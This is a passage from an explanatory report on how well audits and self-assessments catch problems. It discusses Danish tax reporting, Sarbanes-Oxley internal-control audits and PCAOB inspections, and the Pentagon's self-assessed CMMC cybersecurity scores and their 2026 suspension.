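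The experiment randomised who was audited or sent a letter, but not whose income a third party reported, so the gap between 0.3% and 37% is not purely the effect of third-party reporting. Self-employed people may differ from employees in honesty, and their more complicated accounts are easier to get wrong. Danish tax officials rarely impose fines because they find it hard to tell a mistake from fraud, and the 37% must include some honest error. The audits will also have missed some evasion, probably more where auditors had no outside figure to compare with the taxpayer's.

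These figures are better evidence for independent data than for independent auditors. An employer reports an employee's salary without giving an opinion on whether the employee has complied with tax law, and the tax authority compares that figure with the employee's return. A security assessor, by contrast, normally forms an opinion from documents, interviews and demonstrations that the company provides, so even an assessor who is entirely independent of the company may have no independent data to check.

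Some security requirements could be checked through third-party reports, as in the Danish tax system. A cloud host, for example, might report directly to the Pentagon which of a contractor's machines lack the latest updates. But nobody outside the building routinely records whether staff escort visitors. Third-party reports are also less reliable when the parties are close enough to collude, as when the owner of a small business and an employee agree to keep wages off the books.

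### Complex technical audits

The Gujarat researchers could check an auditor's work because a second team could take readings from the same chimney. A security assessor has to judge whether protections work across a whole network, and two competent assessors may honestly disagree. Without an agreed right answer, repeating the assessment measures how much the assessors disagree, and some of that disagreement may come from the second assessor's error.

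Researchers can get around this by creating the right answer themselves. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Similarly, in a technical audit, researchers could plant known faults in a system, assign assessors at random, and count how many of those faults the assessors report. This would measure how well assessors find the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, but it would not uncover faults that nobody had imagined or show that a system is safe once its planted faults are removed.

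Sample size is a harder problem. If one kind of assessor catches 50% of serious faults and another catches 70%, a trial needs about 90 assessments of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Pentagon has enough contractors for such a trial. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, so randomising them could not settle whether their auditors should be assigned or paid centrally. Researchers could instead have many audit teams examine copies of the same system, with some teams working for the developer and others for a central body. But the teams would know they were in an experiment and might work harder than usual.

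Laboratory experiments also tend to simplify the search for problems, which is much of the difficulty of a technical audit. Pensamiento and Valdés gave their auditors ready-made evidence to compare how different auditors used the same information. *Procurement under Imperfect Verification* is a registered experiment on whether to audit suppliers at random or target particular ones. In each round, an automated audit reveals one supplier's true effort. This design can test where a buyer should direct its checks, but the checks never fail.

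Random assignment may also need adapting where an assessor takes months to understand a system. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex settings such as financial auditing, an assigned auditor might stay with a client for more than a year. The longer term could let the auditor recover the cost of learning the client's books, but it would also give the auditor more time to grow close to the client.

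A trial can also draw on better auditors than a national requirement could. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the reformed system than the researchers needed. When a law suddenly requires thousands of audits, less experienced auditors may end up doing them. Breuer, Le and Vetter (2023), in *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors*, found that mandatory company audits created extra demand from smaller companies with little interest in an audit for its own sake, and that smaller audit firms and less experienced auditors met this demand.

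## Sarbanes-Oxley: company reports on internal controls with and without an auditor

Every American public company must report each year on whether its own financial controls work, and larger companies must also have an auditor test them. Congress introduced these requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals and bankruptcies at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Because the rules depend largely on size, researchers can compare fairly similar companies with and without the auditor's test.

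### What the act requires

Internal control over financial reporting means the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. For example, a company might stop the employee who adds suppliers to the payment system from approving payments to them. If one employee can do both, the control is weak even if that employee never steals. A material weakness is a flaw, or a combination of flaws, that creates a reasonable possibility that a serious error in the accounts will go unnoticed. According to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), managers who know of even one material weakness cannot call their controls effective.

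Section 302 of the act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally sign a certificate with each quarterly and annual report. They state that to their knowledge the report contains no important falsehood, that they have evaluated the company's controls, and that they have told the auditor about any serious weakness and any fraud by managers. Section 906 requires another certificate and sets criminal penalties, including up to 20 years in prison for an executive who wilfully certifies a false report.

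Section 404(a) requires management to assess the controls as of the last day of the financial year and publish its conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to test the controls and publish its own opinion, which can contradict management's. The auditor checks whether each important control would work as designed and whether staff follow it. The company pays the auditor for this work, and the same auditor also audits the company's accounts.

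The act also created the PCAOB, a board that registers and inspects audit firms, writes their standards and can punish them. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and the others at least every three years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its budget.

Companies that are exempt from section 404(b) still have an outside auditor for their accounts. That auditor considers the company's internal controls when planning its work and must tell management and the board's audit committee about any material weakness it finds, but it doesn't give the public an opinion on the controls. Studies of the exemption therefore compare companies under more outside scrutiny with companies under less, so they probably understate how much companies would get wrong if they had no outside auditor.

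### How the exemptions create a natural experiment

Whether a company must comply with section 404(b) depends mainly on its public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. Companies with a float of $75m or more have had to comply since 2004. The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for smaller companies until Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. Congress then exempted most newly listed companies in 2012, and in 2020 the SEC exempted companies with larger floats but little revenue. The table gives the rules that GAO recorded in June 2025.

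| Type of company | Public float | Yearly revenue | Must an auditor test its controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Under $75m | Any | No |
| Medium, low revenue | $75m to $700m | Under $100m | No |
| Medium | $75m to $700m | $100m or more | Yes |
| Large | $700m or more | Any | Yes |
| Newly listed ("emerging growth company") | Usually under $700m | Under $1.235bn | No, for up to five years |

Researchers can compare companies just above and just below $75m, but the rules on either side of that line changed over time. Until late 2007, companies below it did not have to publish management's assessment or have an auditor test their controls, so early studies compare companies subject to both requirements with companies subject to neither. Only later studies can compare companies that had an auditor's test with companies that had management's assessment alone.

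Companies can also partly control whether their float falls above or below the threshold, for instance by buying back shares. Peter Iliev dealt with this in his 2010 *Journal of Finance* paper, the best-known study of the early period, by sorting companies according to their float in 2002, before they had any reason to manipulate it.

### What the auditor's test costs

Iliev found that section 404 roughly doubled audit fees at companies near the threshold. It also made their reported earnings more cautious, as Congress had intended. But the net effect of complying was to reduce the market value of small companies, which suggests that investors thought the cost exceeded the benefit. Those were the most expensive years, before the PCAOB replaced its standard for auditing controls in 2007 with one that removed procedures it considered unnecessary.

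Later estimates are lower. GAO followed 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2020 and 2022. The median increase in their audit fees was $219,000 (13%) in the year of the change. It was $80,000 in the year before, as some had their controls tested early, and $47,000 in the year after. Growing companies pay more for audits, so GAO also adjusted for revenue and found that fees were 19% higher when the companies were subject to the auditor's test. GAO cautions that its sample does not represent all public companies.

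In a survey of 1,454 companies from around 2007 and 2008, which GAO cites, the auditor's work made up 48% of the average company's spending on section 404. The average company spent $676,000 on that work, $434,000 on its own staff, $208,000 on consultants and $83,000 on other expenses. Most of the spending beyond the auditor's work went to documenting and testing controls, which an exempt company still has to do to some extent for management's own assessment.

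These costs weigh more heavily on small companies because the costs rise much more slowly than revenue. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, companies with revenue between $1bn and $10bn spent an average of $1m to $1.3m on internal compliance work, and those above $10bn spent about $1.8m. A biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would raise its audit fees from $500,000 to $1m and add $400,000 in internal costs. A biotechnology company with no product to sell yet would otherwise spend that money on scientists and clinical trials.

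Auditors and companies disagree with the PCAOB about why the costs remain high. One audit committee member told GAO that the company's auditor had spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024. The member said the increase was far more than the company's growth could explain and blamed pressure from PCAOB inspectors. PCAOB officials replied that the standard has not changed since 2007. Both could be right, because an auditor who fears criticism from inspectors may do more than the standard requires.

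### The case for exempting small companies

PYMNTS's *House Committee Hearing Assesses Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Impact on Capital Markets* reports that Ann Wagner, who chairs the House subcommittee on capital markets, has called the auditor's test a "duplicative audit". She is partly right, since an auditor who examines the accounts should find many of the errors that weak controls let through. But under section 404(b), auditing standards require tests that an ordinary audit would not normally include, and these can reveal a weakness before it has caused an error.

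William Kinney and Marcy Shepardson (2011) provided some of the best evidence for the exemption. They studied small companies around 2007, when companies below $75m began publishing management's assessment without an auditor's opinion on it. Disclosures of material weaknesses rose substantially, even though the only outside check was the ordinary audit of the accounts. Audit fees rose by more than 50% at companies that became subject to section 404(b) between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8% at companies already subject to it. Kinney and Shepardson concluded that management's report and an ordinary audit might be a cost-effective alternative for small companies.

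Restatement rates also give the exemption some support. A company must announce a restatement when it discovers an important error in accounts it has already published. SEC figures for 2014 to 2016 show that small exempt companies made material restatements at an average rate of 2.5% a year. The rate was 2.7% at medium-sized companies whose auditors tested their controls, 1.5% at large companies and 4.0% at newly listed ones, which are exempt but also young and often growing fast. Data over a longer period look worse for the exemption. In 2023, exempt companies made 62% of all restatements, though they make up only about half of public companies.

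Restatements are a poor measure of errors because a company restates its accounts only after somebody finds a mistake. A company with weak controls may make more mistakes and discover fewer of them. Similar restatement rates could therefore mean that exempt companies keep equally accurate accounts, or that more of their errors go undetected.

### Weaknesses that exempt companies do not report

According to a summary by freewritings.law (2018), Ge, Koester and McVay's *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (2017) examined 5,302 companies exempt from the auditor's report and estimated that 9.3% of those reporting effective controls had ineffective ones. The figure is a statistical estimate because nobody went back to test the controls. It includes both companies whose managers had not noticed a weakness and companies whose managers had noticed one but kept quiet.

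Ge and colleagues then estimated what the exemption saved and cost from 2007 to 2014. Exempt companies saved $388m in audit fees, or about $73,000 each. But companies that failed to report weaknesses, and so did not fix them, lost an estimated $719m in operating performance. Their shares also lost an estimated $935m in value, later than they would have if the companies had disclosed the weaknesses.

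Adding the last two figures together would overstate the cost of the exemption, because much of the $935m moved from one investor to another. Someone who buys an overpriced share loses money, but the seller gains it. The $719m is closer to a real loss, and by itself it is almost twice the saving in fees. But it depends on the assumption that an auditor would have found the weaknesses and that the companies would then have fixed them. The comparison also covers only fees, not the time that staff would have spent on the auditor's questions.

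Every exempt company saves the fee for an auditor's test of its controls, while the harm is concentrated among the minority with undisclosed weaknesses. If the 9.3% estimate is right, about ten companies with effective controls would have to pay for the test for each company whose false report it might correct. Investors cannot tell beforehand which reports are false.

Investors may therefore charge all exempt companies more for capital. Several studies in GAO's review found that newly listed companies sold their shares for less, or had wider gaps between buying and selling prices, after the 2012 law relaxed their obligations. But the law also let them publish fewer years of accounts and disclose less about executives' pay, so nobody can attribute the whole effect to the lack of an auditor's opinion. Coates and Srinivasan's *SOX After Ten Years* reviewed a decade of research on Sarbanes-Oxley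 as a whole and found that the research supported no conclusion about the act's net costs.

An exempt company can still hire an auditor to test its controls, and since 2020 a box on the front of the annual report has shown investors whether it did. One credit rating agency told GAO that voluntary testing might not affect a company's rating, while others said it would increase their confidence.

### What auditors miss

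Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) looked at companies that had to restate their accounts and later traced the errors to weak controls. The weaknesses must have existed when the companies published the wrong figures, so under an effective system the companies would have reported them then. Only about a third did. The share fell over time, even though auditors were gaining experience with the act.

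Companies were less likely to have reported an existing weakness if they needed to raise money, had a large audit firm, or paid their auditor more for non-audit services. They were more likely to have reported it if the auditor had put in more effort or if the management or auditor had recently changed. The results for effort and non-audit fees fit DeAngelo's distinction between finding a problem and reporting it, since more effort should help an auditor find weaknesses, while higher fees for other services give it a reason not to report them. The result for large audit firms does not fit DeAngelo's prediction that they would be more independent. Large firms may make their clients fix the obvious weaknesses early, leaving ones that are harder to find.

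A later study by Camélia Radu and Aline Segalin Zanella (2023), summarised by GAO, compared 53 companies that restated their accounts with 53 that did not. All were large enough to need an auditor's opinion on their controls. Auditors had given adverse opinions to 34% of the companies that restated and about 6% of those that did not. An adverse opinion was therefore informative, but two-thirds of the companies that later restated had received a clean opinion.

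At these rates, if 27 of 1,000 companies restate their accounts in a year (the average SEC rate for medium-sized companies), auditors would have given adverse opinions to nine of the 27 and to 55 of the other 973. Only about one adverse opinion in seven would precede a restatement. Many of the other 55 may still have been correct, because a material weakness is only a possibility of error, and a company that hears about it can fix it before it causes one.

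GAO cites an industry study in which 97% of reports on controls issued within a year after a company announced a material restatement disclosed at least one weakness. Some of this must be hindsight, since an error in the accounts is strong evidence that a control failed. Rice and Weber's method has the same problem, because a weakness that seems obvious after a restatement may have been hard to see before it.

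Deliberate fraud is even harder to detect. Dain Donelson and colleagues (2017), whose study is also in GAO's review, examined 127 accounting frauds and found that auditors had reported a material weakness beforehand in 36 of them, or 28%. Senior managers who intend to falsify the accounts can often override controls that work well for everyone else.

All these studies count what auditors published, so they miss some of the benefit of audits. Management and the auditor judge the controls as of the last day of the financial year. If an auditor finds a weakness in June and the company fixes it by year-end, both can truthfully report that the controls are effective, and the studies would not count the weakness the auditor found.

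### Inspecting the auditors

PCAOB inspectors review an auditor's files to judge whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In 2024 they examined parts of more than 800 audits at 171 firms. According to PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), 39% of these audits had a serious deficiency, down from 46% the year before. The rate was 61% at smaller firms that were outside the international accounting networks and were inspected only every three years.

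The results for the six largest firms, which Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, set out, have since improved sharply:

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| The four firms above, combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
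| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

A deficient audit can still reach the right conclusion, because an auditor may approve accurate accounts without having done enough work to know that they are accurate. The Center for Audit Quality, responding to the 2025 results on the audit industry's behalf, wrote in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspection findings show how firms comply with standards and are not meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm. Inspectors also often cannot tell whether a company's accounts were wrong. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) explains that they see the auditor's files and the company's public reports but have no direct access to the company's managers or books.

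The rates also exaggerate how common deficiencies are, because inspectors choose most audits because they are risky. According to the KPMG report, from 2023 to 2025 inspectors found deficiencies in 31 of the 139 KPMG audits they chose for risk (22%) and in five of the 47 they chose at random or to study a particular topic (11%). The numbers are small, but they suggest that KPMG's ordinary audits were deficient about half as often as its risky ones.

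Auditors seem to have particular trouble with internal controls. The PCAOB's report on KPMG for 2025 cites auditing standards 21 times in describing the serious deficiencies, 15 of them to the standard for auditing controls. In some audits KPMG had not properly tested the controls it chose, and in others it had not tested any control that addressed an important risk. An investor who reads a clean opinion on a company's controls cannot tell whether the audit had these deficiencies, because the PCAOB's reports do not name the companies.

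BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm, was a far worse case. It had so many public-company clients that the PCAOB inspected it every year. In May 2024 the SEC found that the firm had failed to follow auditing standards in work that went into more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023. Its staff had copied files from the previous year's audits, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm agreed to pay a $12m penalty and its owner $2m, and the SEC permanently barred both from auditing public companies. Hundreds of companies then needed another auditor.

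These clients had complied with the requirement to hire an independent auditor, and some may have believed they were getting a real audit. The PCAOB had registered and inspected the firm, but the firm still invented evidence for years. Its files looked like those of a firm that had done the work. Similarly, some of the pollution auditors in Gujarat had probably never taken the readings they reported.

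Even so, inspection appears to improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors in foreign countries that let PCAOB inspectors in with auditors in countries that did not. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect reported more material weaknesses at their clients and issued more warnings that a client might fail. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections became possible.

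### Doubts about the 2025 results

In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, questions whether the largest firms really improved so much in one year. Kramer calculates that if the earlier trend had continued, the four largest firms would have had a combined deficiency rate of 14% to 17% in 2025. The actual rate was 8%. The odds that chance alone explains the fall from 2024 are about 1 in 14,000, but the auditors may have become better or the inspectors more lenient.

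EY attributes its results to a $1bn investment in technology and staff. Kramer thinks it more likely that the PCAOB's board, or the SEC, removed some of the inspectors' findings. Audit firms have 30 days to object to a draft of their inspection report, and the board can then change it. The four reports for 2024 all have the same date, but the dates of those for 2025 span nine weeks, and EY's is the last. Kramer also asks whether officials who used to work at EY stayed out of decisions about that firm's report. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that the new PCAOB chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor.

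Kramer admits that this is speculation. The act keeps the drafts and the firms' objections confidential, but a company's audit committee could ask its auditor what changed between the draft and the final report, and Congress could probably demand the same information from the PCAOB. Until one of them does, the published rates for 2025 are weaker evidence of better auditing than they look, because they could also reflect a lenient board, which would be a form of captured checker one level above the auditor.

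### The rules in late 2026

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt far more companies from having an auditor test their controls. Only companies whose public float had been at least $2bn for two years in a row would still need the audit (Goodwin, *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*, 2026). The SEC estimated that 26.7% of companies would become exempt (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*). Management at every company would still have to assess its own controls. The SEC had not adopted the proposal by the end of October.

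The law professor George Georgiev doubts that the SEC has the authority to do this. Congress defined the permanent exemption by the SEC's own size categories, so the SEC can widen the exemption by redefining them. In a letter to the commission, Georgiev (2026) supports simpler categories but objects that about 81% of the companies in the SEC's analysis would have reduced disclosure and no auditor's test. Congress meant the relief for new companies to be temporary, but the proposal would make it permanent for any company that stays below the size threshold.

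The research on small companies offers little support for a $2bn threshold, because Iliev, Kinney and Shepardson, and Ge and colleagues all studied much smaller companies. An extra fee of $219,000 is about 0.3% of a $75m float. Even if the auditor's test cost a company with a $1.5bn float $1m a year, that would be less than 0.1% of its float. Larger companies may well misreport their controls less often than small ones, but researchers have had little chance to find out, because most companies of that size have had an auditor's test since 2004.

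The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish the PCAOB as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. It also cut the PCAOB's budget for 2026 by 9.4% to $362m, according to CFO Dive, though the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, called the board's mission "crucial". Enforcement had been unusually heavy under the PCAOB's previous chair, Erica Williams. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* reports that 76% of all the penalties in the board's history for auditing violations date from her three and a half years in office, which ended in July 2025.

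The new board still punishes audit firms. In November 2026 it took away the registration of 97 firms, the largest such group in its history (O'Bannon, 2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*). A week later it announced five specialist enforcement units, which Prickett (2026) describes in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* as a way to strengthen investigations.

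The PCAOB plans to change its inspections further, by concentrating on audit firms' quality-control systems instead of on deficiencies in particular audits (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). A new standard for those systems takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*). A good system should improve every audit a firm does, including those that are never inspected. But a firm can have a convincing system on paper and still do poor audits, and only an inspector who opens individual files will notice. The public may also learn less, because the act keeps the PCAOB's criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm resolves them within 12 months.

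## Defence contractors: self-assessed security scores and government re-inspection

Researchers who studied Sarbanes-Oxley had to estimate how many exempt companies had weak controls they did not report, because nobody went back to test the controls. The Pentagon, by contrast, has sent its own inspectors to some of the contractors that assess their own cybersecurity. It also spent more than six years preparing to require outside assessments for much of the industry, then suspended the plan four months before it was due to take effect.

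### How the score works

The 110 security requirements come from NIST SP 800-171, a document published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. They protect "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret enough to classify but which the government must still safeguard. One requires multi-factor authentication, meaning that users prove their identity with something besides a password. Others concern activity logs, software updates and written security plans. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit body that accredits CMMC's assessors, counts 320 objectives under the 110 requirements.

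A contractor starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each unmet requirement, depending on how much the gap could hurt security. A contractor that met no requirements would score −203.

A company that scores zero has lost 110 of a possible 313 points, or about a third, although the score can look like total failure. An official who sees only the total also cannot tell how many requirements a company has missed. A company that scores 51 has lost 59 points, and it could have missed as few as 13 requirements if most of them are heavily weighted, or about 50 if they are minor.

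According to BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*, a contractor now needs at least 88 points to post a self-assessment at the 110-requirement level. Under the Department of War's rules, the contractor then has 180 days to fix any permitted gaps, and it checks the fixes itself.

Before CMMC took over, the Pentagon called a contractor's self-assessment "Basic" and trusted it less than the "Medium" and "High" assessments done by government staff. All three used the same scoring system, so a contractor could have both its own score and one from inspectors. The gap between the two scores would be the most direct measure of how well contractors judge their own security.

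### From a contract clause to CMMC

According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the Pentagon has required contractors with controlled information to meet the 110 requirements since 2016. At first, a company attested to its security by accepting a contract that contained the clause. In July 2019 the Pentagon's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, reported that contractors were not consistently doing what the clause required. Congress ordered a common framework that December, and the first version of CMMC appeared in an interim rule in September 2020.

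Contractors objected to the cost. In November 2021 the Pentagon announced a simpler version with three levels, which let companies with less critical information assess themselves. The Federal Register (2024), in which the US government publishes its rules, records both the interim rule and this announcement. The programme's main rule came out in October 2024, and a second rule putting CMMC into contracts followed in September 2025. Subcontractors must also submit self-assessment results and affirm that they remain compliant (Federal Register, 2025).

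Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025, more than six years after the Inspector General's report, and generally required only self-assessments. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*, the next phase would have required companies, from November 2026, to pass an outside assessment to win contracts involving the more important controlled information. Government assessments for the most critical programmes would have followed a year later.

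On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, reports that a companion memo told officials to remove both private and government assessments from contracts. The most sensitive programmes therefore lost a mandatory inspection that did not depend on private assessors. The Pentagon can still inspect selected contractors. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* suggests that the risk of a fraud suit over a false score may have grown now that self-assessment is the main check.

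### What government inspectors found

The 2019 audit predates the scoring database, so it checked whether contractors had put the requirements in place, not whether they had scored themselves accurately. The Inspector General audited universities and other research contractors in 2022, and in 2023 reported on weaknesses that had recurred across its audits. The findings show serious gaps at companies whose contracts forbade them, but because the auditors did not choose contractors at random, the findings can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are among the roughly 200,000 companies that supply the Pentagon.

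An official at the Defense Contract Management Agency, whose assessment centre carries out the Pentagon's own inspections, has said that only 25% of the companies it assessed complied. That sounds disastrous, but it depends heavily on what counts as compliance. If a company must meet all 110 requirements, one lapse is enough to fail. Suppose that each company has a 98.75% chance of meeting any given requirement, and that the lapses are independent of one another. The chance of meeting all 110 is then

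0.9875¹¹⁰ ≈ 25%,

even though the average company has missed fewer than two. In practice lapses probably cluster, since a company that neglects its logs is likely to neglect its updates too. In that case some of the companies that failed were much worse than this. The 25% figure fits either picture, whereas the average score from the same inspections would help to tell them apart.

The agency also chooses which companies to visit. If it concentrates on those with the most sensitive work, its results could be better or worse than the whole industry's, because these companies have more to protect but often run larger, more complicated networks.

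A contractor can fail to comply without attesting falsely. If it gives itself a score of −12 and then fails a government inspection, it has told the truth. Measuring how often contractors overstate their security requires comparing each company's own score with the inspectors' score for the same systems. In Gujarat, that kind of comparison showed that auditors were passing most of the readings that broke the limit.

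MITRE (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, argued that contract terms and self-assessment had failed to deter contractors from neglecting the security requirements. MITRE helped to write those requirements and advised the Pentagon on CMMC, so it was defending a programme it had worked on. But deterrence theory predicts the same failure when companies win contracts by claiming compliance and are rarely inspected.

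The suspension gives the Pentagon a chance to measure the problem. If it inspected 200 self-assessed contractors at random, it could estimate the share with overstated scores to within about seven percentage points. Kaplow and Shavell's model suggests concentrating instead on companies that report perfect or nearly perfect scores. That would deter more exaggeration but reveal less about other contractors. Combining the two approaches would cost little compared with assessing the whole industry.

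### Rising scores and falling confidence

In the absence of such data, the best-known evidence on self-assessed scores comes from contractors' own opinions of them. Merrill Research surveyed 302 defence contractors in 2026 for CyberSheath, which sells cybersecurity compliance services. MeriTalk (2026) reported the results alongside those of earlier years:

| Year | Average self-assessed score | Extremely or very confident that the score is accurate |
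|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −25 | not reported |
| 2023 | −15 | not reported |
| 2024 | −12 | 94% |
| 2025 | +33 | 89% |
| 2026 | +51 | 65% |

CyberSheath has an interest in contractors doubting their scores, since those who do may buy its help. The survey also covers only contractors who agreed to answer, and 67% of them, or about 200, had submitted a score. A fall from 89% to 65% is too large to be sampling noise in groups of that size, but the companies that answered in 2026 may have differed from those that answered the year before.

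Contractors were most confident in their scores when those scores were worst. This makes sense because few companies would invent a score of −12, and a company that admits to missing many requirements is probably right. Higher scores leave more room for companies to mark themselves too generously. They also became more valuable once the Pentagon began to require them for contracts.

A healthier explanation for the fall in confidence may be that CMMC requires a senior official to affirm the company's compliance, and an official who must sign is more likely to ask awkward questions about the evidence. Some companies may have made real improvements that raised their scores while also becoming more aware of what they cannot prove.

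The scores are evidence against widespread lying. If most contractors claimed whatever score they needed, the average would be at or above the 88-point threshold instead of 37 points below it. A smaller group could still be exaggerating without it being apparent from the average.

Of the surveyed contractors that had been through a third-party assessment, 63% said they had passed at the first attempt. Most of the other 37% had professional help, since 97% of all the assessed companies had used an adviser or a managed service provider to prepare. The assessed companies were probably better prepared than average, because outside assessments were not yet compulsory across the industry and are too expensive to book without some expectation of passing. The result therefore suggests that honest error is common even among companies that are trying hard, though MeriTalk does not report how many of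 the surveyed companies had been assessed.

### Gaps in the approval of assessors

An assessor can correct such errors only if it is competent. CMMC's assessment firms must meet 12 conditions before they can certify anyone, such as passing a review of foreign ownership, signing a code of conduct, setting up an appeals process and employing certified staff. The Cyber AB verifies ten of the conditions, and the Pentagon's assessment centre is involved in the other two, including a test of whether the firm itself meets the 110 requirements.

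The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) reviewed the approval of 11 firms. All 11 had met ten of the 12 conditions, but the audit found gaps in the other two. The Cyber AB had approved two firms without keeping a signed agreement and code of conduct on file. It had approved four without verifying that the quality-control lead held the right certificate. For all 11, it had not adequately verified that the firm had both a certified assessor and a certified quality-control lead on staff or under contract.

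The auditors traced these lapses to the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer, which had no process for checking the Cyber AB's approvals. The office planned to rely solely on the Cyber AB's compliance with an international standard for accreditation bodies. When the report came out, Pentagon officials had not agreed to fully address five of the auditors' ten recommendations.

The government's own part of the process had generally worked. The unverified staff matter more than the missing signatures, because an assessment can be right without a signature but depends on the judgement of the people who carry it out. The Inspector General examined the firms' credentials, not their assessments, so the review does not show how often certified contractors fall short. To measure that, government inspectors would have to re-inspect some of the contractors, much as the PCAOB reopens the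 files of company auditors. The sample of 11 firms was also small, given that more than 110 had approval by August 2026.

The audit shows how easily a chain of verification can end up depending on trust. The contractor's customer relied on the assessment firm, the firm's approval depended on the Cyber AB, and the Pentagon had no routine way to check whether the Cyber AB had done its job. Directly re-inspecting a few contractors would test the whole chain at once, while adding another accreditation layer above the Cyber AB would lengthen it.

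### Too few assessors

In March 2026, GAO examined the Pentagon's plans for CMMC against seven elements of a sound strategy and found that the plans fully addressed all but one, the outside factors that could derail the programme. Officials told GAO that they had not assessed and documented how they would cope if private assessors could not meet demand. They could waive the requirement for an outside assessment, but GAO warned that frequent waivers would not resolve the shortage of assessors and could undermine the programme. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to document such risks and plan for them.

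Four months later, the shortage was one of the Pentagon's main reasons for suspending the second phase. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, told reporters that more than 100,000 companies would need an outside assessment and that only about 100 firms could provide one. Experts had similarly warned in May that the programme needed thousands of assessment firms to shorten waiting times and lower fees, according to *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026).

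Assessment capacity depends more on the number of assessors than on the number of firms that employ them. The Cyber AB counts over 1,100 certified assessors and says each assessment needs three, including one for quality control. That is enough for about 370 teams. Certificates last three years, so 100,000 companies would need about 33,000 assessments a year. Each team would have to complete about 90 a year, or nearly two a week, examining 320 objectives at each company.

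Actual output has been far lower, with about 2,000 contractors certified since early 2025, or roughly 100 a month. At that rate, the first round would take about 80 years. The Cyber AB replies that the number of assessors was growing steadily and would have been sufficient by the end of 2028, when the rollout was due to finish. That would have required capacity to grow many times over in little more than two years. Such rapid growth would also have brought in many inexperienced assessors, as mandatory company audits did in the study by Breuer and colleagues.

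Limited assessment capacity is a reason to phase in assessments slowly or to start with the companies that hold information that would do the most damage if leaked. It is a weaker reason to remove the requirement from existing contracts, including those of companies that had already found an assessor. In *Reforming CMMC RFI*, the assessment firm Redspin commended the pause and agreed that the existing model would not scale to 100,000 companies, even though the firm stood to gain from a rule that forced them all to buy assessments.

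### What the suspension saves

The War Department (2026) presented the suspension mainly as relief for small businesses. Davies said CMMC imposed prohibitive costs on them, and Michael Duffey, the official in charge of acquisition, said paperwork was shutting out the start-ups and manufacturers that the military needs. Assessments cannot make up for the loss when a small company with a useful product decides not to sell to the Pentagon.

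MeriTalk reports that the department relied on estimates by the Small Business Administration, a government agency. Certification would cost a small business $593,800 with an outside assessment and about $388,600 with a self-assessment. Self-assessment therefore saves a company $205,200, or about 35% of the total. The remaining 65% is the cost of complying at all, which companies must still pay under the suspension.

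The difference comes to about $6.8bn a year when spread over a certificate's three-year life and multiplied by 100,000 companies. That is close to the $7bn a year that, according to DefenseScoop, the later phases might have cost small and medium-sized businesses. But the estimate per company looks high. The contractors in the CyberSheath survey, many of them not small, spent an average of $155,204 a year on all their cybersecurity. One small business's certification would use up nearly four years of that average budget. The two figures measure different things, according to the survey's report, so the comparison is only a reason for caution.

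An outside assessment costs more than the assessor's fee. The Cyber AB, which had to pass a government assessment of its own computers, reports that it hired a security provider, bought a government version of Microsoft's cloud software and paid for a practice assessment. It also wrote many documents, some only because it was unsure how much detail the assessor would want. A company that assesses itself still needs most of the security, but it can skip the practice assessment and will probably write fewer documents.

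Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how much theft the assessments would have prevented. Neither the War Department's announcement nor the Cyber AB's reply included an estimate of this. An estimate would be hard to produce, because a contractor may not know that anyone has copied its drawings. Without one, the department could put a dollar figure on the costs of assessment but not on the benefits.

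### The accreditation body's defence

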